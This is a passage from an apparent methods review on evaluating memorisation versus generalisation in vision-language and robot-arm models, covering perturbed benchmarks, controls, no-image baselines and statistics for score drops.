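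Zhou and colleagues also moved objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the shift exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5 had some success up to 0.4 units. The researchers describe these variations as small, but if the units are metres, as is usual in this kind of simulator, 0.2 units is 20 cm, a long way on a tabletop. A model that can locate objects should cope with that, but the result doesn't show that a shift of a centimetre or two causes total failure.

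The results for new surroundings fit the idea of replay less well. A different background wouldn't affect an arm that only repeated its movements, yet when the surroundings changed, OpenVLA succeeded 98% of the time in the Goal suite and 0% in the Object suite. The background evidently affects what the model does, even though it shouldn't.

### Reaching for an object that isn't there

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a robot told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the target object from a scene, the arm still followed nearly the same path and tried to grasp it. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm put the salad dressing in the basket as usual.

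The gibberish test is hard to interpret because "xxx" has no right response. A person who had put salad dressing in a basket 50 times might reasonably do it again. Grasping at an empty spot is more clearly a mistake, since the camera images show that nothing is there. The new tasks provide better evidence than either of these results because they have a correct outcome, which all three models almost always failed to reach.

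In another example, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. All three VLAs scored at least 94% on each job separately, so if the combined task only required both jobs to work, we would expect them to succeed at least about 88% of the time (0.94 × 0.94). Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to memorised movements. A more specific explanation is that the arm begins the second job from a position that no demonstration of that job started from. VLAs can be very sensitive to the arm's starting position. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that changing the starting pose reduced π0's success rate from 94.2% to 6.6%.

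### When rewording makes little difference

Fei and colleagues tested ten VLAs with seven kinds of change. Rewording the instruction lowered success rates by an average of 25 percentage points, and only new backgrounds had a smaller effect. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, lost only 15.6 points. It may have understood the new wording, picked out a few familiar keywords, or ignored the instruction.

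Some of the new instructions avoided the usual names, describing a plate, for instance, as a flat surface for holding food, so keywords were an unlikely explanation. Fei and colleagues therefore left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before in the Object suite.

They then asked for a different object in the same scene, and success fell almost to zero. In the examples they show, the arm still carried out the old task. When asked for butter, it picked up the alphabet soup, and when asked for tomato sauce, it picked up the butter. A reworded instruction is a same-answer variant, so it needs to be paired with a changed-answer variant such as this one.

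The models lost 25 points on average when their instructions changed. A model that ignored its instructions completely would have lost nothing, so Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that almost all the models ignore theirs. The results for each suite suggest a narrower conclusion, that rewording does more harm when a model needs the instructions to identify its task. Nine of the ten VLAs did better on reworded Object tasks than on reworded Goal tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, scored 99.0% in the Object suite and 53.2% in the Goal suite. A model can largely tell its task from the scene in the Object suite, whereas all ten Goal tasks share one scene, so it has to use the words.

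Without an instruction, a model cannot determine which of the ten Goal tasks it should do. It is therefore surprising that Fei and colleagues report a significant drop in performance with blank instructions only in the Long suite.

When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the camera images, success fell to nearly zero, so the models do depend on the images and don't just replay a fixed sequence of movements. They seem to use the images to recognise a familiar situation and guide a familiar movement.

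Training on more varied demonstrations helped with some changes more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 further demonstrations with new camera angles, lighting, wording and other variations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera angles, but only from 47.6% to 55.1% on reworded Goal tasks.

### A remembered place or the object itself

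A model could use its instruction and still fail to look for the object. If "butter" always meant the same spot on the table during training, the model may have learned to link the word to that spot. Zhang and colleagues separated this possibility from the others by keeping a familiar scene, asking for a different object in it, and recording where the gripper first closed:

| What guides the arm | Where the gripper should close |
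|---|---|
| The scene | On the object from the scene's original task |
| A place linked to the instruction | Where the requested object stood in training |
| The requested object in the image | On the requested object |

They tested six VLAs. Three of them, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the original task's object, as in Fei and colleagues' examples. The other three, π0, π0.5 and a variant of π0, mostly went to where the requested object had stood in training, so they used the instruction to choose a memorised location. A test that recorded only success or failure would have given both groups nearly the same score.

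π0.5 did sometimes find an object that had moved. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another one, it reached the requested object in 29 of 200 runs, not counting places that it might have known from other tasks. To find out why it didn't do so more often, they blocked one of two routes inside the model at a time. On one route, the model's representation of the image takes in the instruction, and the part that generates movements then reads that representation. On the other, the movement part reads the instruction directly.

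| Route blocked | Runs that reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |

The route through the image therefore helps the arm find the object, while the direct route pulls it towards where the object used to be. When the objects are in their usual places, both routes lead to the same spot, so the standard LIBERO test can't distinguish them. With this layout, π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 runs even without the direct route.

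Zhang and colleagues also developed a correction that strengthens the effect of the image route and cancels that of the direct route. Without further training, it raised π0.5's success rate on moved objects in the Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8%. The model already had part of the skill, but remembered places overrode it, much as recalled leg counts seemed to override counting in Wang and colleagues' large Qwen model. The corrected model still failed most of the time, so interference from remembered places can't fully explain the failures.

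### Lifting heavier objects

Models might also replay the way they handle an object once they have found it. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made containers heavier in 23 LIBERO tasks. A milk carton, for example, went from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. In 13 tasks the instruction mentioned that the container was full, and in the other 10 the contents were visible. People lift heavier objects more slowly, so Xu checked whether six VLAs changed their first ten commands after grasping the object. The measure was

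*R* = (average difference between commands in the original and changed tasks) / (average difference between repeated runs of the same task).

If *R* is close to 1, the heavier object changed the commands no more than running the task again would. Most results were close to 1, and the exceptions didn't show sensible adaptation either. SmolVLA, a small open model, lifted more slowly when the instruction said "full", but it did the same when the instruction said "empty". Two other models lifted faster when they could see the contents.

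Success fell for every model, but much of the drop had little to do with weight. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% when the instruction described the container as full, and rewording the object's name without adding weight lowered it nearly as much. Calling the container full and adding the weight lowered success by at most 8 points more than calling it empty did, for any model. The tasks with visible contents had no version with weightless contents, so part of the drop on those tasks may come from the container's unfamiliar look.

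These results are weaker evidence of replay than the tests with moved objects. An arm that repeats its path to an object's old position will miss the object, but an arm that repeats the same lift can often raise a heavier carton. The models also had little chance to learn about weight from LIBERO, where every object has the same density, so weight depends only on size. Xu's test shows that the models didn't use the hints about weight, but it doesn't show that they would have failed to learn from demonstrations in which weight mattered.

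### A reasoning model on the same tasks

A different kind of robot model does much better when the goal changes. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, to control a robot arm. At each turn, the model looks at the camera images, reasons in writing and outputs where the gripper should go next. Ordinary control software then moves the arm. The model learned by RL without demonstrations and received a reward only when it completed the task.

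The untrained model succeeded in about 2% of runs in the Spatial, Object and Goal suites and 0.4% in the Long suite. As in the RL that Lu and colleagues studied, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. At a success rate of 0.4%, every attempt would fail in about 97% of groups of eight. Tang and colleagues therefore left the Long suite out of training at first. After training on the other three, the model completed 39.0% of the Long runs, although it had never practised those tasks. Training on all four suites then raised its overall success rate on LIBERO to 74.4%.

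Two leading OpenAI models were also tested on the same tasks, without additional training. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.6% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 76.2%. At medium effort, both scored just under 50%.

π0.5 did better than all of these on ordinary LIBERO tasks, but not on the changed ones:

| LIBERO-PRO change | π0.5 | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 74.4% |
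| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
| Moved objects | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Restyled objects | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Average of the four changes | 53.3% | 62.1% |

The two models' overall averages are fairly close because half of the changes leave the required movement the same. On the two changes that require a new movement, π0.5 averages about 11% and the reasoning model 57%. The reasoning model's 57.4% on new tasks also provides a control that LIBERO-PRO lacked. It shows that many of these tasks can be done, so impossible tasks can't explain π0.5's near-total failure.

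The reasoning model lost about as much from restyled objects (14 points) as from moved objects or a new task (17 points each). We would expect a model that replays movements to lose less from restyling, which leaves the required movement mostly the same. The reasoning model's main difficulty may be seeing and grasping unfamiliar-looking objects.

Tang and colleagues also ran 30 trials on a real two-armed robot, which none of their models had trained on. The tasks were to pick up various objects and to push three blocks into a row.

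| Model | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0 of 30 |
| Trained on LIBERO only | 7 of 30 |
| Also trained on simulated versions of the two tasks | 18 of 30 |

The 60% in the last row is a rough estimate because it comes from only 30 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%. Success after training only on LIBERO is better evidence of a general skill, because that model hadn't practised either task or used two arms.

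The skill still has a limited range. Across all 42 tasks of RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark that includes the two practised tasks, the final model succeeded in 21 of 540 runs, and 15 of those successes came from the two practised tasks. However, the model ran out of room for its images and reasoning in 370 runs, so many of the failures were not due to a lack of skill.

### Why the reasoning model did better

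Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about a task rather than imitating demonstrations, but their comparison can't establish this, mainly because the two models differ in training method, size, written reasoning and the way they control the arm. Tang and colleagues also took π0.5's scores from earlier work instead of running the model themselves. Those scores are probably sound, since Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 on moved objects in the Object suite and got 16.6%, close to the 17% in *LIBERO-PRO*.

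Reasoning seems to matter. When Tang and colleagues set their model to low effort, its success rate on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. But the model was trained only at high effort, so some of the drop may come from the mismatch with its training.

A closer comparison of training methods comes from Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same OpenVLA model either by SFT on demonstrations or by RL, using a different set of simulated tasks:

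| Test | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 82% | 92% |
| Changes in appearance | 74% | 76% |
| Changes in language | 60% | 75% |
| Changes in action | 46% | 82% |
| Average of the changed conditions | 62% | 77% |

RL scored 15 points higher than SFT under changed conditions, but it also scored 10 points higher under familiar ones. Its clearest advantage was on changes in action, where the SFT model lost 36 points and the RL model lost only 10. The training method can therefore make a large difference even with the same model. RL also kept its advantage when Poyarkov and colleagues used the SFT model to guide it. That version scored 77% under changed conditions after half as much practice, which suggests that learning from demonstrations doesn't in itself prevent a model from coping with change.

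Researchers could investigate what caused the gap on LIBERO-PRO by training four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, using SFT or RL, each with and without written reasoning, and giving them all the same new tasks. The result is hard to predict. In Lin and colleagues' card game, a model trained by SFT on worked reasoning handled new card values about as well as one trained by RL, so a robot model trained on demonstrations with written reasoning might do much better than π0.5.

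## Ruling out other reasons for a failure or a pass

Tang and colleagues' results showed that π0.5's failures were not mainly due to the tasks being impossible. Most tests need similar checks, because a model can fail a variant for reasons unrelated to memorisation or pass one without having the skill.

### Controls for a failure

| Other cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The variant is harder | Test an equally hard item on which the suspected pattern doesn't give a wrong answer |
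| The image is unclear or badly made | Have people answer from the same image, and use the same editing tool to make a change that leaves the answer alone |
| The question is ambiguous | Reword it, or add an example that rules out the other reading |
| The answer is in the wrong format | Score the answers again, accepting any clear format, and count refusals separately |
| The model missed the instruction | Quiz the model on the prompt, or score its answers by the old rule, as in Lin and colleagues' fake environment |
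| An early step failed | Test that step alone, as Fu and colleagues did with single clock hands, or give the model the correct result of the step |

Difficulty is the hardest of these to control for. Suppose a model says "three" when it sees an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. It may be recalling the usual number, or it may be bad at counting four slanted stripes. Testing it on an ordinary Adidas logo doesn't show which explanation is right, because the model can answer correctly from recall.

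A better control is an invented logo with four stripes of the same width, spacing, angle and contrast, made with the same editing tool. The model has no usual number to recall for it. With three-striped versions of both logos, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Logo | Three stripes | Four stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Adidas | 98% | 20% |
| Invented | 85% | 75% |

Accuracy falls by 78 points when the Adidas logo gains a fourth stripe. It also falls by 10 when the invented logo gains one, so four stripes are a little harder to count than three. The most useful comparison is between the two four-stripe logos, which are equally hard to count, so the 55-point gap between them must come from the familiar brand. If the model had scored 20% on both, poor counting would have been enough to explain the failure.

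Vo and colleagues' redrawn pictures, which models still mostly got wrong, were a rough version of this control.

### Faulty puzzles, strict formats and refusals

Much of the evidence on the other controls comes from ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. Each puzzle shows a few small grids of coloured cells before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles follow the format of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) but are easier, and they cover 16 concepts such as "inside and outside".

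Faulty test items alone can lower a score. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with a program and checked them all by hand. They corrected the 6.2% in which the rule was inconsistent or the examples left the intended rule unclear. In an unchecked set with the same fault rate, even a perfect solver could lose about six percentage points.

A puzzle can also be ambiguous without containing a mistake. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule as well as produce the new grid. OpenAI's o3 got 117 of 480 grids wrong when it received the puzzles as text and could run Python code. In 52% of those failures, its stated rule fitted every example but wasn't the one the designers intended. These failures don't show that o3 couldn't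 find a rule, though the designers can reasonably argue that theirs is simpler. One more example in each puzzle might have ruled out the unintended rule.

Strict marking lowered some models' scores much more than others'. Beger and colleagues first accepted a grid only in the exact format they had asked for, then rescored the answers, allowing variations such as brackets around the rows. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 66.0% and o3 at 77.1%. Whether Claude or Gemini looked better at abstract reasoning therefore depended on the marking rule.

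Refusals can matter even more. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra and microscope images, and counted refusals as errors. Claude Opus 5.5 returned 500 empty refusals and at least 274 wrong answers, so it got at most 342 questions right. That is at most 31% of all the questions, but up to 56% of those it answered. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9% overall. The 56% and 54.9% aren't strictly comparable, since the questions Claude refused may have been harder or easier than the rest, but the 31% is clearly a poor measure of how well Claude reads laboratory images.

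### When one early step fails

Researchers often look for the step that failed by reading the model's wrong answers and sorting them by cause. *Beyond What Meets the Eye* (2026) did this for Grok 4.1 Fast on misleading photographs. In 46% of the errors, the model had missed or misread something in the picture. In another 34%, it had seen the relevant details but connected them wrongly.

Han and colleagues sorted 19,595 errors in a similar way. For the median model, the main cause was imprecise reading of the image in 33% of errors and prior knowledge that overrode the image in 22%. For Gemini 4 Argon, the main cause was imprecise reading in 19% of errors and inconsistent reasoning in 30%. Two AI models proposed the labels from the written answers, and experts then reviewed them. These shares are rough because a written answer may not show where the mistake began.

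Giving the model the correct result of the suspect step is more reliable. If a model reads a picture correctly with probability *a* and does the rest of the task correctly with probability *b*, its accuracy is roughly *a* × *b*. Supplying the correct reading makes *a* equal to 1, so the new score estimates *b*.

ConceptARC allows this because evaluators can give the same grid as a picture or as rows of numbers. With Python, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles from text and 29.2% from pictures. The implied value of *a* is 0.292 / 0.756, or about 39%. Beger and colleagues also looked for visual errors directly, such as a wrong grid size or a misplaced object, and found them in 49% of o3's answers to the picture puzzles. This suggests a somewhat higher value for *a*, but by both estimates, much of the failure comes from reading the grid.

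However, the text version may do more than remove the visual step, because it replaces colours with numbers, and a model can find patterns in the numbers that don't exist in the picture. The estimate of *b* may therefore be too high. Neuhaus and colleagues' comparison of maps given as pictures and as coordinates has a similar weakness.

### Three explanations for poor results on medical images

*On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, not the group that studied robot arms) tested several explanations for the same failures. The study gave 20 sets of images to 15 models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3, which are all now old. The 15 models recognised everyday objects well, even in drawings and paintings, but did badly on medical scans and pictures of molecules.

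The paper describes all the medical and molecular results as near-random, which goes too far. Gemini 1.5 classified 57% of skin lesions correctly among seven categories, where guessing would score 14%. On most of the other sets, though, the models were close to chance. The researchers considered three causes:

| Suspected cause | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the task | Longer prompts that explain the field and each category, and a quiz on the prompt | Little gain from the prompts, high marks on the quiz |
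| The visual features are too weak | A linear probe on CLIP's image features | The probe did far better than the models |
| The link from features to answers is faulty | Two, four or eight labelled examples in the prompt | Large gains on several medical sets, no consistent gain on molecules |

They conclude that the faulty link, which they call mapping deficiency, is the main problem. All three tests have weaknesses.

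Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL averaged between 9 and 10 out of 10 on the quiz about the prompts. GPT-2, a very weak text model from 2019, averaged between 3.3 and 6.7, so the questions must have been easy. A model can also repeat an instruction correctly and then not follow it.

With the longer prompts, GPT-4 scored between 2% and 6% on three sets of molecules that each had only two categories. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model was probably refusing or giving answers that the marking didn't accept. These scores are identical to GPT-4V's in an earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, but the scores with ordinary prompts are new. The published comparison therefore seems to mix two models. In the earlier version, which compares each model with itself, longer prompts raised Gemini's average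 by 3.7 points and lowered GPT-4V's by 18.5.

The evidence on visual features is stronger. The probe correctly identified 83% of one set of CT scans and 97% of one set of chest X-rays, whereas GPT-4 identified 43% and 24%. CLIP's features evidently contained the information needed to tell the categories apart, and Zhang and colleagues report that the features of open multimodal models worked about as well. But the probe probably had an easier task on some sets, since it scored 100% on satellite photographs for which the best earlier specialist system had scored 38%.

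With eight labelled examples, GPT-4's accuracy on chest X-rays rose from 45% to 84%, and Gemini's on CT scans rose from 54% to 81%. On one set of molecules, however, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 45% to 40%. Examples may well repair a faulty link, but they also show the model what form the answer should take and how common each answer is. When seven of the eight X-ray examples came from one category, Gemini scored 10 to 13 points lower than with an even split.

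A good control would keep the same examples and shuffle their labels. The model would still see the answer format, the kind of image and the mix of answers, but it could no longer learn which features go with which answer. If the gain disappeared, the case for the faulty link as the explanation would be much stronger.

### What human scores establish

If people can solve an item, the picture must be legible and the question answerable, which rules out several other causes of a model's failure. Their answers don't give a single figure for how hard the item is, because the figure depends heavily on how researchers collect and combine them.

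On ConceptARC, people solved 73% of the puzzles in single attempts, slightly fewer than o3 did from text. But when Beger and colleagues pooled the participants' answers, at least one person had found the intended rule for 476 of the 480 puzzles, or 99%. It is fairer to compare that result with the pooled answers of three models across all settings, which covered 454 puzzles from text and 320 from pictures.

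Majority votes raise human scores too. If 25 people each had a 73% chance of solving a puzzle, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. People tend to make mistakes on the same hard puzzles, so the true gain would be smaller. Even so, an evaluator who compares a human majority vote with a model's single attempt will exaggerate the difference between people and the model.

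Time limits can have an even larger effect, as they did on Vo and colleagues' volunteers. A short limit is useful for studying how people rely on expectations, but a check that an image is clear should give people as long as they want.

People and models also need matching instructions and tools. People saw the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures and drew their answers in an editor. Models usually get the puzzles as text, so comparing o3's 75.6% on text with the human 73% is misleading. o3 scored 29.2% when it also worked from pictures.

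Even with matched instructions, an item that people find easy may be hard for a model, and the reverse. Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between people and models in which of the 16 concepts were hard. These are the scores for two of the concepts, with o3 using Python:

| Concept | People | o3 from text | o3 from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up | 89% | 47% | 23% |
| Count | 61% | 80% | 53% |

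In a "clean up" puzzle, the solver has to remove stray cells and reproduce everything else. The editor that people used had a copy button, which probably made this easy, while the model had to write out every cell. The answer to a "count" puzzle is often a short row of cells. Part of the difference between the two puzzle types therefore comes from how much the solver has to write, rather than from the concept. A human baseline can show that a variant is fair, but only a matched control can show whether it is harder for the model.

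### Passing without the picture

The first check on a pass is the no-image baseline, which is the model's score on the same questions with the pictures removed. If this baseline is well above chance, the full score overstates how much the model learned from the pictures.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes how a model could predict many of the answers in early question sets from the wording, and how a 2017 revision paired similar pictures that gave the same question different answers. In 2024, Chen and colleagues built MMStar by filtering out questions that language models could answer from text alone, then having people check that the remaining questions needed their pictures.

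This kind of filtering helps but doesn't solve the problem. Han and colleagues also removed or revised questions that could be answered from text alone. They then tested all 28 models, including Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without the images. Every model did worse, but average accuracy fell by only 14.5 points, from about 35.5% to about 21%. The models pointed out the missing image and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of cases, though the prompt had asked for an answer.

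Some benchmarks are much harder to answer without the image. Open models scored 34 to 61 points lower on the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* when the image was missing.

The answer options can also help a model that has no picture. *KMMMU* (2026) reports that some questions in its Korean benchmark can be answered by eliminating options. To find out how much the options contribute, *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) uses a second baseline that gives the model the picture and the options but not the question.

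Evaluators often use no-image results to decide which questions to discard, and here luck becomes important. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions correctly without the image, or 46%. Leaving out one model lowered this to between 38% and 46%, depending on the model. The more models an evaluator tests, the more questions at least one of them will get right by chance. If five models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on

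1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

of them, even if the text gave nothing away.

Asadi and colleagues cleaned three benchmarks by discarding every question that any of three models got right without the image. About a quarter of the questions remained. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. MicroVQA offers up to five options per question, so random guessing should score at least 20% on average.

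The cleaning rule probably caused this. It keeps only questions the model got wrong when guessing from the text alone, so if the model gives the same answer after seeing the picture, it will be wrong again. The cleaned score can show whether a picture changes the model's answer, but it underestimates how well the model reads microscope images in general. Asadi and colleagues themselves warn against treating the score as an absolute measure.

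It would be better to run each question several times without the picture, shuffle the options each time, and discard only the questions that models get right more often than they would by guessing.

### Asking the model for its rule

A model may use the picture and still get the right answer by the wrong method. The obvious check is to ask how it got there, which is what Beger and colleagues did with ConceptARC. They sorted the stated rules into three groups: those that matched the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit. These are the results for correct grids, with the puzzles given to models as text and to people as pictures:

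| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

(The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.)

o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of the grids it got right, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its surrounding box. This worked on the examples but would fail if another shape in the stack filled a smaller share of its box.

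The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify 18.8% of people's rules. If those had all been unintended or wrong, the human total would have been 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many were probably just badly written, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

With pictures, the problem was often the reverse:

| Model | Correct grids | Intended rules | Intended rule but wrong grid |
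|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% | 10% |

All of these are shares of the 480 puzzles. Gemini found the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. An evaluator who graded only the grids would have concluded that Gemini understood almost none of the puzzles.

These conclusions depend on whether the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule described the grid that came with it in 92–98% of cases. This is reassuring, but different rules can produce the same grid, and a model could find the answer one way and then write a rule that fits it. Models can also invent explanations entirely. In Asadi and colleagues' study, models confidently described details of missing pictures in over 60% of cases.

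o3's rules also varied more than its answers. When o3 attempted 48 puzzles three times each, its grids were all right or all wrong for 81% of the puzzles, but its rules fell into the same group all three times for only 54%. It may have used different methods on different attempts or described the same method differently.

Some of the unintended rules used the numbers that stand for colours in the text version, for example by treating colour 8 as larger than colour 3. A behavioural test gives more convincing evidence of whether models rely on these numbers. If they do, replacing the numbers should lower accuracy, even though the puzzle stays the same. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in the public ARC puzzles. GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols.

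This supports the idea that the model relied on the usual code, but symbols may also be harder to process than the familiar digits. Assigning the same ten digits to different colours would be a better-matched control because it would change only their order.

Testing each puzzle on more grids would also help, because an unintended rule can easily give the right answer once but is less likely to do so ten times. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their puzzles ten test grids, in text form. The open model Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If each grid had independently had a 63.5% chance of being solved, only about 1% of puzzles would have had ten correct grids. The models therefore seem to have found reliable rules for some puzzles and not for others, which an average over single grids would not show.

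### What a clean result supports

If a model counts four stripes on the invented logo but says "three" for four stripes on the Adidas logo, and gives both answers in the right format, the error is good evidence that the familiar brand changed the answer, at least with that prompt and that amount of reasoning. The correct answer on the invented logo, which is the control, shows that the model can count stripes, so a missing skill doesn't explain the error. If the model failed the control as well, it might lack the skill, but there would be no good evidence that it had memorised anything.

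To pass cleanly, a model must count correctly when the Adidas logo gains or loses a stripe, do no better than chance when the picture is missing, and repeat both results on many new logos. We could then conclude that it uses the picture and doesn't just recall the usual number, but not that it counts as people do, or that it could count twelve stripes if the test stopped at five.

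## Scoring the difference

Once the controls are in place, the evaluator has answers to the original items and to the variants, and must quantify the difference. Researchers use several measures, which can rank the same models differently.

Take an invented test of 200 pairs, each with an original picture and one variant that has a different correct answer:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong | Total |
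|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 96 | 84 | 180 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The model got 180 of the 200 originals right (90%) and 100 of the variants (50%).

### What each measure hides

| Measure | Result here | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 90 − 50 = 40 points | Gains on some items cancel losses on others |
| Relative drop | 40 / 90 = 44% | A fall from 10% to 5% looks worse than this one |
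| Conditional accuracy (accuracy on variants of items first answered correctly) | 96 / 180 = 53% | Some of the first answers were lucky |
| Share of items right in every version | 96 / 200 = 48% | The model may have failed the original too |

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, provide a real case in which the measures disagree. They turned 440 questions about charts into programs, drew ten new charts with different data for each question, and recalculated the answers. These are the averages for the 142 questions from ChartMuseum, the hardest of their three sources:

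| | Nine proprietary models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Original charts | 56.7% | 27.5% |
| Charts with new data | 44.7% | 23.5% |
| Absolute drop | 12.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Relative drop | 20.6% | 14.5% |
| Conditional accuracy | 57.9% | 41.0% |

The open models appear more consistent by either measure of the drop, but mainly because their original scores were lower. When they read the original chart correctly, they were right on only 41% of its variants.

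Overall accuracy can also rise even when a model fails variants of questions it had answered correctly. On charts from scientific papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 68.2% on the originals to 72.6% on the variants, but it failed a fifth of the variants of charts it had read correctly. Its gains on other charts more than offset these losses.

Conditional accuracy has its own bias, because a model gets some items right the first time by luck. Jiang and colleagues also redrew each chart with its data unchanged, which shows how large this effect is. The 15 models together gave 959 correct answers on the original ChartMuseum charts, and they got 744 of those questions (78%) right again on the redrawn charts. For charts with new data, the figure works out at about 55%. Nearly half of the shortfall from 100% therefore appeared even with the same data, so 55% is better compared with 78% than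 with 100%.

None of these measures shows what kind of mistake the model made. After a correct first answer on ChartMuseum, the proprietary models gave the same answer, now wrong, on 9.4% of variants and a different wrong answer on 32.7%. So only about 22% of these failures look like a remembered answer, and even those may have another cause, since a model can misread two similar charts in the same way. The bias rate also helps identify the kind of mistake, because it counts one particular wrong answer.

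When a change comes in several strengths, the evaluator can plot accuracy against strength, as with the robot tests that moved objects by increasing distances, but the scale is hard to choose. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 42 kinds of image damage at three strengths each. Making pictures much darker can look drastic, but the strongest reduction in brightness lowered the scores of nine open models by an average of only 1.6 points on one benchmark, while the mildest "glass blur", which slightly scrambles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. How strong a change looks to people is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it is for a model, and the "mild" levels of different kinds of damage are not comparable.

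A smooth curve can also mislead. If a model fails suddenly on every item, but at a different strength for each one, its average accuracy will decline gradually. Plotting a few items individually would reveal this.

### How certain is the drop?

Each pair in the invented test contributes +1 if the model got only the original right, −1 if it got only the variant right, and 0 otherwise. The mean is (84 − 4)/200 = 0.40, and its standard error, using the paired method that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends, is about

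√{[(84 + 4)/200 − 0.40²] / 200} = √(0.28/200) ≈ 0.037.

The 95% interval is 0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.037, or a drop of about 33 to 47 points. Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated items would give 32 to 48, so pairing narrows the interval only a little here. It narrows the interval more when a model that gets the original right usually gets the variant right too.

McNemar's test asks whether the drop could be luck. It ignores the 112 pairs where the model got both right or both wrong. If the change made no difference, the other 88 pairs should split about evenly, 44 each way. The test statistic is

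(84 − 4)² / (84 + 4) ≈ 73,

and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For small counts, an exact version treats each of these pairs as a coin toss.

The exact test requires the number of items the model lost (right in the original, wrong when altered) and the number it gained (the reverse), which can't be worked out from the two scores alone. For example, Park and colleagues' model with the realistic leak got 228 of the 440 original items right and 220 of the altered ones. It could have lost eight items and gained none, or lost 58 and gained 50. In the first case, the test gives a probability of 0.8% for a split at least this uneven. In the second, the probability is about 50%.

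Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which fails when many variants come from one source image. A model that can't make out the dog in a photograph will probably fail all ten edits of it. If each source has *m* variants and the results within a source have a correlation of *r*, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*.

Suppose the 200 pairs came from 20 photographs with ten edits each, and *r* = 0.5. The factor is 5.5, so the standard error is 2.3 times as large and the interval runs from about 23 to 57 points. Miller found similar increases in practice. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

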